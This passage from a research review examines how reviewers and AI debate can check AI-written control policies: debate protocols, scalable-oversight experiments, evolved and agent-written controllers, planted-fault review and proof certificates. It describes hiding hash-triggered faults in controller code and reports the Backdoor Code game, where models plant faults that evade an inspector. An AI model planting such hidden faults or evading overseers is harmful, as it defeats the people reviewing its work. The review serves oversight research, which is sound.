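$$\text{for every start } x_0 \text{ and every disturbance } w:\quad \max_t T(t) \le 90,$$

and a single start and sequence of disturbances that break the limit refute it. Tests from cold starts would never have found the error, because by the time the liquid reached 85 °C, the temperature difference would have settled at 95 K.

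The defender can now repair the design by having the program also read the block's temperature and switch off when the average of the two temperatures, weighted by heat capacity, reaches 89 °C. Both temperatures end up at this average, and the 2-second delay raises it by only 0.2 K. One energy calculation then covers every permitted start, so the judge no longer has to rely on the challenger to think of the right one.

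### When nobody can find the counterexample

The vessel's starting state consists of two numbers, so a computer could try every combination in steps of 1 K, about 11,000 in all. A plant with 12 such numbers, each with 20 possible values, has about 4 million billion starting states. At one millisecond per simulation, trying them all would take 130,000 years, even without simulating any disturbances. The challenger therefore has to search selectively and may miss a fault.

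A designer could also hide a fault on purpose. For example, a policy could turn the heater fully on when a cryptographic hash of its last ten readings equals a stored number. Both debaters can see this branch in the code, but neither can work out which readings trigger it. In recursive debate, the defender could divide the possible readings into groups and claim that each group is safe, as with the prime number. A judge who reads the code can reject it for containing such a strange branch, but if the policy were a network, the judge would find no readable branch in its weights.

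Prover-estimator debate protects the operator here, because the challenger can assign a small probability of failure to each group. However, the same answer also defeats an honest defender who goes through safe starting states group by group, so how the defender constructs the argument matters a great deal. Redundancy in the plant also helps. Suppose the vessel has a controller, a separate thermostat and a thermal fuse, each of which can keep the liquid below 90 °C even if the other two fail. If the overall claim is false, then all three claims are false, so the challenger exposes the error whichever one it picks, and $\rho$ is 1. Within each device, though, the argument is usually again a chain of parts that must all hold.

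*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models a reviewer who checks randomly chosen requirements and rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. If one of 200 requirements is violated, the reviewer needs 598 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding it, so checking each requirement once is quicker. But reviewers make mistakes, and one who judges 99% of requirements correctly would pass a sound design on all 200 only 13% of the time. Rechecking each failure would prevent most of these false rejections, provided the mistakes are careless ones that the reviewer doesn't repeat.

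Splitting an argument among several reviewers also causes problems. The same paper describes 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Parts that do not add up

All of these theorems assume that the decomposition is valid. Li and colleagues require a rule that always combines correct answers about the parts into a correct answer about the whole, and people must be able to verify easily that it does. For a controller, this can be the hardest claim to verify.

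Suppose a second controller regulates the amount of liquid in the vessel, and its specification allows any level from half full to full. The repaired heater program assumes a full vessel. At half level, the block holds nearly 10% of the total heat capacity instead of 5%, so the program calculates the wrong average and the liquid reaches about 93.5 °C. Both controllers meet their specifications, and a challenger could check every claim about each controller without finding a false one. The error is in inferring from this that the liquid stays below 90 °C.

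Engineers can reduce this risk by writing each controller's assumptions next to its guarantees. The heater's claim would then begin "if the vessel is full", and a reviewer would look for another claim that shows it is. This becomes difficult when controllers depend on each other. If the level controller releases liquid according to the liquid's temperature, its guarantee assumes that the heater works properly, while the heater's guarantee assumes that the liquid is at the right level. The argument would be circular, so someone has to analyse the two loops together.

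### The simulator and the vessel

The plant model differs from the other four parts because the debaters may not know whether it is right. If the block stores 7 kJ per kelvin instead of 5, the repaired controller lets the liquid reach 90.9 °C, but two debaters who use the same simulator would agree on 89.2 °C. Competition between them reveals what one of them knows or can work out, but neither can work out the block's actual heat capacity from the simulator's code.

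The operator can settle this by heating the full vessel, cutting the power and measuring how much further the temperature rises. It should rise 4.75 K if the model is right, or 6.4 K if the block stores 7 kJ. The model of doubly-efficient debate allows for such tests, because the judge's questions can stand for sensor readings as well as human opinions. A good challenger would therefore ask for the measurement most likely to prove the defender wrong. However, the result covers only the test conditions, and further debate cannot extend it to a block that has aged for five years.

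### Experiments on debate and code

The most quoted numbers on how well oversight works against stronger systems come from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). They had language models play games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. They compared the players using Elo ratings, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in 11.

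In the study's Debate game, two models argued for opposing answers to a question and a third judged. In Backdoor Code, an attacker hid a fault in a Python program taken from a programming contest, and an inspector looked for it. The altered program had to pass the original tests, give a wrong output on an input that the attacker chose, and not raise the inspector's suspicion. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the study puts the success rate of oversight at 51.7% for Debate and 10.0% for Backdoor Code.

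Engels and colleagues calculated these outcomes by fitting curves to the results of the games and projecting what would happen if trusted models oversaw stronger ones, possibly through a chain of intermediate models. The games themselves were less one-sided. Even the strongest attackers did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest inspectors. Stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot. The backdoors were often obvious to humans, and the models date from the GPT-4o generation.

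The two figures don't show that debate would raise the success rate of code inspection from 10% to 52%, because debate was tested on question-answering tasks and the inspector in Backdoor Code had no critic to suggest an input on which the program fails. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closer to design review because it adds such a critic. A strong model wrote solutions to 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. A critic running the same model could agree or disagree with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate was compared with consultancy, which has no critic. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

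| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

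The last column covers only correct verdicts. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, which the study treats as the more robust estimate.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. Where it helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A design reviewer needs this kind of improvement most. Nearly all of it came from the critic's first message rather than from later rebuttals. This explanation of when debate helps is still a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairs of models.

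*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a program that had to decide whether a tree with $n$ nodes could have subtree sizes adding up to $s$. The program accepted some totals that were too small. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is $2n-1$ and gave a failing case. The judge traced an input with $n=3$ and $s=3$, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and reversed its verdict.

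In the other example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed for $n=0$. The judge confidently dismissed the objection after drawing up a table of checks that included a special case for $n=0$, which the program did not contain. A controller's reviewer can avoid this error by running the counterexample in the simulator instead of reasoning about it. It then matters less that the weaker judges' main failing was to accept or dismiss an objection without checking it.

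Debate can also make a judge less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% in one comparison but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%. The drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.068), but it fits the pattern that debate helps only some judges.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of such protocols. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever the AI says. If the AI is usually right, this judge is very accurate but provides no oversight. They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. In a small trial with 100 school mathematics questions and one judge model, debate scored highest on this measure, and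 consultancy scored lower than giving the judge no help. For a controller, this means testing reviewers on designs with known faults as well as on sound ones, because a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time if 95% of submitted designs are safe.

Nobody appears to have published a test of debate on the safety of a physical controller. The closest work is *Debate2Create* (2025), in which language-model agents propose and criticise robot bodies and the reward functions used to train them. The exchange is meant to produce better robots, so it doesn't test whether a judge can tell a safe design from an unsafe one. Researchers could run such a test cheaply in simulation, starting from ControlHarbor's plants and grader. They would need to add controllers with known faults, a critic that searches for counterexamples, and reviewers who judge the designs with and without the critic's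 help.

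## Can a reviewer tell from policy code how the controller will behave?

A reviewer can often tell from policy code which command the controller will give for a particular measurement. Predicting what the machine will do over the next minute is harder, because later measurements depend on how the machine responds to each command, which the code doesn't describe. Most research on readable policies reports code length and the controller's score, but neither measures whether a reader could have predicted a failure such as a fall.

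Developers can get a readable policy by copying a trained network into rules, having a language model improve a program over many rounds, or asking an AI coding agent to write the controller as an engineer would.

### Copying a network into rules

Distillation means copying a network into a simpler model. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) first runs the network in a simulator and records its commands, including in states slightly different from the ones it normally visits. It then divides the possible states into regions, fits a linear formula for the command in each region, and merges neighbouring regions that can share a formula. To improve the copy, it runs the copy in the simulator, finds states where the copy and the network disagree, and fits the formulas again.

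One of their examples is Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth until it can climb out of a valley. The resulting two-rule policy sets the acceleration to $0.8x + 0.4$ in one region and $0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9$ everywhere else. The position $x$ and the velocity $v$ both run from 0 to 1, so the first formula is always positive and the second always negative. The car therefore pushes one way inside the region and the other way outside it. Nobody could see this in the network's weights, and the two rules perform as well as the network.

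A controller that closely copies another's commands can still behave differently. A small error in one command changes the next state, which leads to a different next command, and the two controllers' behavior diverges. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared methods and found that smaller command errors did not always mean better performance. Balancing two linked rods on a moving cart was especially sensitive to small deviations.

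This matters for review because the operator has to decide whether to run the network or the rules. If the network still controls the system and the rules are used only to explain it, the reviewer has approved a controller that isn't in use. Running the rules themselves avoids this problem.

The rules can also reveal faults in the network. Many machines are symmetric, so a rule for tilting left should also work for tilting right when mirrored. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues let mirrored rules override the network in parts of the state space, and took a higher score as evidence that the network was weak there. They judged the rules' readability by counting parameters and having six language models grade the rules on 15 questions, and left a study with human readers for future work.

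### Evolving a program

A language model can also search for a good program without a trained network to copy. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, use the following loop:

1. Engineers write a description of the task, a starter program, and a function that simulates the plant and returns a score.
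2. The system puts two of the best programs so far into a prompt, and the language model writes new ones that are meant to improve on them.
3. The system replaces every number in a new program with an adjustable parameter.
4. An optimiser varies these parameters for 100 rounds, simulates the plant each time and keeps the changes that raise the score.
5. The tuned program goes into a database, from which the system picks examples for the next prompt. Better programs are more likely to be picked.

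The language model therefore determines the structure, and the optimiser sets the numbers. Bosio and colleagues added the optimiser because language models are poor at estimating precise values. It raised a simulated four-legged robot's score from 33.8 to 152.5. All the final policies have fewer than 35 lines.

These programs are short but odd to read. In one task, the controller moves a cup to catch a ball on a string. Its code adjusts the cup's horizontal position only if the distance between two coordinates is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so the test always succeeds and has no effect. The vertical adjustment has a similar test. The policy for another four-legged robot contains a branch that can never run, because any state that meets its condition also meets the condition of the branch before it. The same policy ends by adding random noise to its commands, so identical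 measurements produce slightly different movements.

The variable names can be wrong as well. The program for a running robot begins with a note that the first eight of its 17 inputs are positions and the rest are velocities. It then stores the fourth, fifth and sixth inputs in a variable called `vel`. A reviewer who trusts the name will conclude that the first joint responds to speed, when it responds to a position. The language model wrote the names and comments, and the search selects programs only by their score, so a misleading name does not lower a program's score.

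Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, used GPT-4o to evolve a program that is much easier to follow. It lands a simulated spacecraft. The simplified version printed in the paper has three phases. Above a height of 0.6, in the simulator's units, it fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 1.0. The speed limit is 0.5 between heights of 0.6 and 0.2, and 0.2 below that. The program checks the falling speed before the tilt, so it doesn't straighten a tilted craft until the craft has slowed down.

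From this, a reviewer can predict that a craft falling at 0.9 will not brake until it reaches a height of 0.6. Whether it then slows down in time depends on gravity and the engine's thrust, which are not in the code. The full program has 59 lines and landed successfully in 70% of attempts. A network trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, landed in 60% but had a higher average reward (214 against 144). Guo and colleagues say that people can audit and certify such a program, but they didn't test this, for example by asking readers to pick out the 30% of starts from which it fails.

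In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) give the language model images of what the controller did as well as a score, so it can diagnose a failure before revising the code. Each program comes with a short explanation of its strategy, and the system keeps a record of how the program developed. This record could help a reviewer find out when and why a strange line of code appeared. The explanations need checking, though, because the system selects programs for their performance, not for whether the explanation matches the code.

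### Controllers written by coding agents

A coding agent works more like an engineer. It writes a program, simulates the plant, looks at the results and revises. For ControlHarbor, Wei and colleagues ran 330 such sessions in late 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The benchmark's 44 tasks cover 13 plants, from a pendulum to a line of 20 vehicles and a humanoid robot. The rules forbade neural networks and gradient-based learning, and the agents had no internet access. Each agent had an hour, during which it could test its controller from five visible starting conditions. The grader then tested the controller from hidden starting conditions, 40 in the case of the legged robots. Of the 330 sessions, 215 passed.

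The hardest tasks involved a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and the humanoid. In one set of tasks, the controller had to cover a certain distance and reach at least 90% of the return (the total reward) of a network trained by reinforcement learning. Each robot had nine sessions, of which three succeeded for the walker, three for the humanoid and one for the hopper. The best programs for the walker and the humanoid achieved a higher return than the networks.

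Wei and colleagues tested the successful controllers on altered robots. The table shows how often four of the controllers stayed upright and moved forward in 16 runs per condition. The first three came from tasks that asked only for speed, though the second came from a variant in which the agent had no ready-made tuning tool. The fourth came from a task that also asked for robustness. SIMBICON is a walking method published in 2007.

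| Controller | Return | Normal robot | Torso 20% heavier | Friction 30% lower | Motors 20% weaker | Gravity 10% stronger | 75 N push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, linear law | 3450 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Hopper, linear law (no tuning tool) | 3328 | 94% | 75% | 0% | 69% | 100% | – |
| Humanoid, SIMBICON (speed only) | 6315 | 94% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Humanoid, SIMBICON (speed and robustness) | 6027 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

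The hopper policy with a return of 3450 nearly matched the network's 3532 but fell under every change. A reviewer who knew only that the policy was linear could not have predicted this, because another linear policy coped well with stronger gravity. Recognising SIMBICON in the humanoid's code would also not have been enough to predict whether it would fall, because one SIMBICON controller almost always fell and the other almost never did.

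The main difference between the two SIMBICON tasks was the specification. When Wei and colleagues asked for both speed and robustness, 2 of 9 sessions on the humanoid achieved both. A network trained with domain randomisation, in which the simulator kept varying the robot's physical properties, failed this test. However, the test included only changes that the ordinary reference network could already handle, so that network passes automatically, and the result doesn't show that written controllers are more robust than networks in general. With pushes of 100 N, a network trained with a wider range of variations stayed up in 95% of runs, while all nine agent sessions failed and the best written controller stayed up in 67.5%.

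The agents also had trouble judging their own controllers. In 42 of the 115 failed sessions, the controller had looked adequate in the agent's last test from the five visible starting conditions. Five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, so the agents had weak evidence even though they had written the code. Some may have known this but run out of time.

Other results suggest that readable code is useful to later designers. When the agents began with a slow-walking controller written by a different model, 7 of 8 sessions produced one that walked briskly, compared with 4 of 9 sessions that began with an empty controller. For the fastest pace, the figures were 7 of 9 and 2 of 10. But an agent can make a working controller faster without understanding why it works, so these figures measure how easy the code is to modify, not how well anyone could predict its behaviour.

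All the agents came from one company, each model had only about three attempts at a task, and all the plants were simulated. The claim that engineers can read the programs is also untested. Wei and colleagues had a language model read each submitted file once to classify its method, but they did not ask any engineer to predict from the code which robots would fall.

### Short code with unexplained numbers

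The hopper's linear law multiplies each measurement by a number, called a gain, and adds up the results. This arithmetic is easy to follow, but the gains are hard to review because the agent found them by an automated search, and the only reason for a particular value is that it scored well.

A made-up controller with a single gain shows why this matters. Suppose an error $x$ grows by half at every step unless the controller corrects it:

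$$x_{t+1} = 1.5\,x_t + b\,u_t, \qquad u_t = -0.6\,x_t.$$

Here $b$ is the strength of the motor. With $b = 1$, each step multiplies the error by $1.5 - 0.6 = 0.9$, so the error shrinks. If the motor is 20% weaker, $b$ is 0.8 and the factor becomes $1.5 - 0.48 = 1.02$, so the error grows until the machine fails. With a gain of 1.5, the factor would be 0.3 for the weaker motor. A search might still settle on a gain of 0.6, for instance if the score penalised the largest command.

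A reviewer who sees only the one-line policy cannot tell whether 0.6 is safe, because that depends on the 1.5 and on $b$, which belong to the plant. With one measurement and one motor, the reviewer can look these up and do the arithmetic. A hopper has several joints that affect one another, and its dynamics change each time the foot touches the ground, so a reviewer learns very little from reading its gains one by one.

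The structure of policy code is a much better guide to behaviour when a theory connects the two. On the easier ControlHarbor plants, the agents mostly wrote textbook controllers, which nearly always worked. For example, all 12 sessions on the two swing-up tasks passed. For the line of vehicles, the agents chose gains that meet a known condition for preventing a small speed change from growing as it travels down the line, and a reviewer can check the gains against that condition. The theory applies to an idealised plant, but it at least provides a reason for each number. According to Wei and colleagues, no such theory covers the walking controllers.

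A reviewer could therefore ask where each number in a policy comes from. An engineer may have calculated it from the physics, copied it from the specification or found it by search. Numbers found by search need extra tests on altered plants, and a critic in a debate could suggest which tests to run. For the 3450 hopper, any of the four changes in the table would be a counterexample.

### Google's scheduler and the bin-packing critique

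AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs in much the same way as the loop above, wrote a rule for Borg, which assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in use for more than a year and continuously recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. According to the announcement, the practical advantages of human-readable code are that it is easy to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

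Researchers have examined a similar claim about an earlier system more closely. In 2023, Google DeepMind used FunSearch to evolve rules for bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one by one and have to go into as few bins as possible. The developers wrote that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tried to interpret the bin packing rules and found them largely opaque even to experts.

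The easier of the two FunSearch programs examined, called c12, is a list of tests on how much space an item would leave in a bin. It picks a bin with at most 7 units left over if there is one. Otherwise, it takes the first bin with more than 21 units left. An empty bin always qualifies, so the program never picks a bin with an amount in between, and the ten lines that rank those bins have no effect.

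The code also doesn't show why this works. Herrmann and Pallez think it works because every training item had a size of at least 20. A bin with 15 units left can never be used again, so it is better to leave more room or almost none. On sequences of 500 items, c12 used about 2% fewer bins than the standard rule of choosing the tightest fit. With fewer than 90 items, it did worse than that rule. To predict this, a reader would need to know about the items as well as the code, just as a reviewer of the one-line controller needs to know the motor's strength.

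The other program, c14, has only four lines below its heading but is much harder to understand. One line subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score, so the choice depends partly on the order in which the bins are stored. Herrmann and Pallez say that at this point the code alone no longer explains the behaviour, and they needed several sets of experiments to work out what the program does. In a talk a few months earlier, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics* (2025), they said that it roughly follows this rule. If the item would fill a bin exactly, the program uses that bin. Otherwise, it picks the emptiest open bin that would still have more than about 20 units left, and if there is none, it opens a new bin. They could write this rule in one line of Python, but the language model had not found that version.

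Understanding the programs helped Herrmann and Pallez design a simple rule with two adjustable numbers that performs better and works on a wider range of problems. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) had tested five evolved rules on many kinds of bin-packing problems, and according to Herrmann and Pallez, this showed that many such rules do poorly outside a narrow range.

Google may still be right about its scheduler, because the critique concerns different programs, written by an older model. The experts eventually succeeded, partly because they could simplify the code and test the result, which is hard to do with a network's weights. This supports the claim that readable code is easier to debug. But the best evidence that the scheduler is predictable is its year of operation, and a network with the same record would have the same evidence in its favour. The operator of a new furnace has no such record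 when the reviewer has to decide.

### How well reviewers find planted faults

A controller's code can also contain ordinary programming faults, such as a limit that one function sets and another does not enforce. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) tested whether the way code is written affects how many faults a weak reviewer finds. Winninger specified 11 faults and had Claude Opus 4.6 add them to a program of about 500 lines for evaluating language models. None of the faults made the normal tests fail. The reviewer was a small version of Google's Gemma 4.

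One version of the program was ordinary Python, and the other followed strict conventions that software tools enforced. In the second version, functions had to declare exactly what kind of data they accept and return, and most data could not change once created. Rules that apply to a whole module went at the top of its file instead of in a separate document. In half the tests, the reviewer also had a tool of about 200 lines that looks up the documentation for any part of the program.

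The reviewer read one function at a time in several passes and asked one question per pass, such as whether the function's behavior matched its name and description. In the table, precision is the share of the reviewer's warnings that were correct.

| Program | Documentation tool | Faults found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 100% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 100% |
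| Strict conventions | No | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 88.9% |
| Strict conventions | Yes | 10 of 11 (90.9%) | 95.7% |

Most of the improvement came from three faults that broke a rule for the whole program. The reviewer missed all three in the ordinary version without the tool and found all three in the strict version. The strict version helped partly because it showed the reviewer the relevant rule, while the ordinary version kept it in a document that someone reading one function at a time wouldn't open. For a controller, this suggests writing a limit such as "heater power never exceeds 10 kW" next to the code that sets the power.

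Winninger calls the experiment preliminary. It used only 11 faults, so each one changes the result by nine percentage points. An earlier version with a single pass and eight faults gave the opposite result. The reviewer found five faults in the ordinary program and four in the strict one with the tool. The instructions to the reviewer may therefore matter as much as the code.

The planted faults also differ from the hopper policy's weakness. Each fault made part of the program break a rule or do something it shouldn't, which a careful reader can in principle see. The hopper's code did what its author intended, and a gain of 0.6 is a valid number. Strict conventions can help a reviewer find code that contradicts its documentation, but not a correctly coded gain that is too small for a weaker motor. To find that, someone has to test the controller on altered plants or prove something about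 it.

### Testing whether people understand the code

Readable code helps oversight only if someone has read it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, worry that this is becoming rarer as AI systems write more of the code. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code was growing while people wrote fewer review comments per line. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code.

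The proposed comprehension audit works like an oral exam. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to a system or a completed experiment, and studies it. The people responsible then have to explain it without help from AI. They must thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and how they carried out the work, but they only need good familiarity with the findings. They don't have to explain a large neural network's behavior beyond what the field understands. One person doesn't have to know everything, as long as someone on the team can explain each important aspect.

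If the team fails an audit, it must stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it must wait until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures lead to stricter measures, including withdrawing earlier releases. Because auditors check only a sample, the process takes a small part of the team's time. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to read code more carefully when they know they may have to explain it. They designed the audits for companies that develop advanced AI, and they have not yet reported a trial.

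A controller's team could be given the same exam, and gains found by search would make it difficult. An engineer could explain how the search worked and which plants it used, but not why the gain is 0.6. Under the standard that Bodkin and colleagues set for implementation behaviour, the engineer would at least have to know what happens when the motor gets weaker. An auditor can check this more directly than most explanations of software, by asking the engineer to predict what the controller will do with a motor at 80% strength before anyone runs the simulator.

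## What can be proved about a controller before it runs?

An engineer can answer the auditor's question about the weaker motor with a proof instead of a prediction. In the made-up example from the previous section, each step multiplies the error $x$ by $1.5 - 0.6b$, where $b$ is the strength of the motor. Let $V(x) = x^2$. One step changes $V$ from $x^2$ to $(1.5 - 0.6b)^2x^2$, which is smaller whenever $b$ is between 5/6 and 25/6. For any motor in this range, the error shrinks towards zero from every starting value. The controller therefore works with a motor up to 16% weaker than intended.

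This took only some algebra and a well-chosen function, $V$, with no simulation or list of starting values. $V$ is a certificate. The two main types are Lyapunov functions, which prove stability, and barrier functions, which prove safety.

### Inequalities instead of trajectories

A Lyapunov function works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If friction makes the ball lose height whenever it isn't at the bottom, it must end up at the bottom, whatever path it takes. Let $f_\pi(x)$ be the rate at which the state changes when the policy $\pi$ controls the plant, and put the target state at $x = 0$. A Lyapunov function $V$ satisfies

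$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0 \ \text{ and }\ \nabla V(x)\cdot f_\pi(x)<0 \ \text{ for every other } x.$$

The last expression is the rate at which $V$ changes as the plant moves. If the conditions hold in a region around the target, the state returns to the target after any small enough disturbance. To guarantee this return from every possible state, $V$ must also grow without limit as the state moves away from the target, as $x^2$ does.

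A barrier function $B$ separates the permitted starting states from the unsafe ones:

$$\begin{aligned} B(x) &\ge 0 && \text{for every starting state},\\ B(x) &< 0 && \text{for every unsafe state},\\ \nabla B(x)\cdot f_\pi(x) &> 0 && \text{wherever } B(x)=0. \end{aligned}$$

To become unsafe, the plant would have to pass through a state where $B$ is zero and falling. The third condition rules this out, because $B$ is rising at all such states. (Some authors reverse the signs.)

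Both types of certificate replace a question about trajectories with a question about single states. A plant has infinitely many trajectories, and engineers usually can't write a formula for any of them. But they can calculate $f_\pi(x)$ for a given state directly from the plant model and the policy, so each condition is an inequality that they may be able to prove or disprove for all states at once using algebra. The energy calculation for the repaired vessel worked similarly, which is why it applied to every permitted starting state.

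The difficulty is finding the function. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) points out that no algorithm can decide safety for every plant, even if their dynamics are very simple. Engineers have traditionally guessed the form of the function from experience and used software to fit its coefficients. If they don't find a function that works, the plant may still be safe.

### A worked example

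Language models can now do much of the guessing. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, describe a system in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposes a certificate, and a policy if the plant needs one, and other programs check the proposal. One of their examples has two state variables and two commands:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2 + u_0,\qquad \dot x_2 = -0.3x_1 - 0.2(1+\cos x_1)\,x_2 - 0.1x_1^3 + u_1.$$

A dot means a rate of change. The system is a mathematical test case, though its second equation resembles that of a spring with friction. The state starts within 0.6 of the origin, the unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2), and each command must stay between −1 and 1.

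The model proposed the policy

$$u_0 = -\frac{x_1}{1+x_1^2},\qquad u_1 = -\frac{x_2}{1+x_2^2}$$

and the barrier function $B(x) = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 and negative outside it. This left four statements to prove, called proof obligations:

| Obligation | Why it is true | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| The commands always stay between −1 and 1 | $x/(1+x^2)$ is never larger than 0.5 or smaller than −0.5 | cvc5 |
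| $B \ge 0$ at every starting state | $B$ is at least 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 there | Z3 |
| $B < 0$ at every unsafe state | The nearest unsafe state is 1.83 from the origin, so $B$ is at most −2.34 | Z3 |
| $B$ is rising everywhere on the circle | See the calculation below | Lean |

Z3 and cvc5 are automatic solvers. To prove the second obligation, the system uses the solver to search for a starting state where $B$ is negative. If the solver proves that none exists, the obligation holds. If it finds one, that state is a counterexample, and the language model has to propose something else.

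The solvers couldn't settle the fourth obligation because it contains a cosine. Z3 and Yices can't handle cosines. A third solver, dReal, can, but it needs bounds on the variables, which here range over the whole plane. Only cvc5 could attempt the problem, and it reached its time limit of 30 seconds.

The system then turned to Lean, a proof assistant. Lean checks every step of a formal proof written by a person or, as here, a language model. Let $g(z)$ stand for $z^2/(1+z^2)$. The proof starts from the rate of change of $B$:

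$$\dot B = 2g(x_1)+2g(x_2)-\left(1.4-0.2x_1^2\right)x_1x_2+0.4\,(1+\cos x_1)\,x_2^2.$$

On the circle, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, so neither square is greater than 1. The first term is therefore at least $x_1^2$ and the second at least $x_2^2$, which makes their sum at least 1. The bracket in the third term lies between 1.2 and 1.4, and $|x_1x_2|$ is at most 0.5, so this term can lower the total by at most 0.7. The last term can't be negative. So $B$ rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

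Lean rejected the model's first two attempts, one for an incomplete lemma name and one for applying a lemma incorrectly. The model wrote a third attempt using Lean's error messages, and it passed.

A reviewer can use the 0.3 to work out how much error in the plant model the proof tolerates. Suppose the real plant has an extra push $d$ added to the right-hand sides of the two equations. On the circle, this lowers $\dot B$ by at most $2|d|$, so the proof still works for any push smaller than 0.15. Stronger pushes may be harmless too, but this proof doesn't cover them.

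### How often AI systems find a certificate

Cao and colleagues tested their system on 105 problems. They took 80 from earlier work, made 11 harder versions of existing problems, and created 14 new ones with five to ten state variables. The system had 40 minutes and up to five proposals for each problem.

| Problems solved | Earlier work (80) | Harder versions (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
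| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| Solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full system | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

The full system solved 77.1% of the problems, 17.1 percentage points more than one-shot proposals. The one-shot figure counts the full system's runs that succeeded without any feedback, not runs from a separate experiment, so these proposals had the benefit of the solvers and Lean. Most of the 24 failures came from running out of time, and the failures don't show that the plants are unsafe.

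Taheri and colleagues reported an even larger benefit from feedback a year earlier. Their benchmark contains 100 plants with up to eight state variables, and 68 of the plants also need a policy. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 with a single prompt and 90 when it could look up solutions to similar problems and revise its proposals after failed checks. The figures for GPT-4o were 17 and 46.

However, many of these problems are easier than their size suggests. In one published example, two of the four state variables decay to zero by themselves and have no effect on the other two. When Cao and colleagues collected problems for their benchmark, they kept 32 of the 100 and rejected 54 for reasons such as extra variables like these or a policy that cancels the difficult terms. They kept none of the nine problems with five or more state variables.

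A much smaller model can also learn to write barrier functions. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 100,000 plants and matching barriers. They created each pair by choosing a random polynomial as the barrier and then constructing a plant for which it works. The model solved 61.0% of 1,000 test problems, against 58.7% for FOSSIL 2.0, an existing tool that trains neural networks as certificates. FOSSIL did better on plants with two or three state variables, but the new model did better on those with four or five, solving 50.0% of the five-variable problems against FOSSIL's 24.3%.

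Ren and Zhao generated the test problems the same way as the training data, which guaranteed that every test plant had a polynomial barrier. An engineer can't be sure that a real plant has one. FOSSIL's results suggest how much the choice of problems matters, because the same tool certified only 8 of the 49 systems that Cao and colleagues tried it on.

### What the reviewer still has to judge

When a proof is machine-checked, the reviewer doesn't have to follow the algebra or trust the AI system that wrote it. In the worked example, a reviewer could skip the Lean proof and read only the two equations, the starting set, the unsafe set, the command limits and the theorem. These fit on half a page, but an error in any of them would mean the proof didn't apply to the real plant.

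The proof does not show that the plant model is accurate. Lean would accept a proof about the heated vessel even if the model used the wrong heat capacity for the block.

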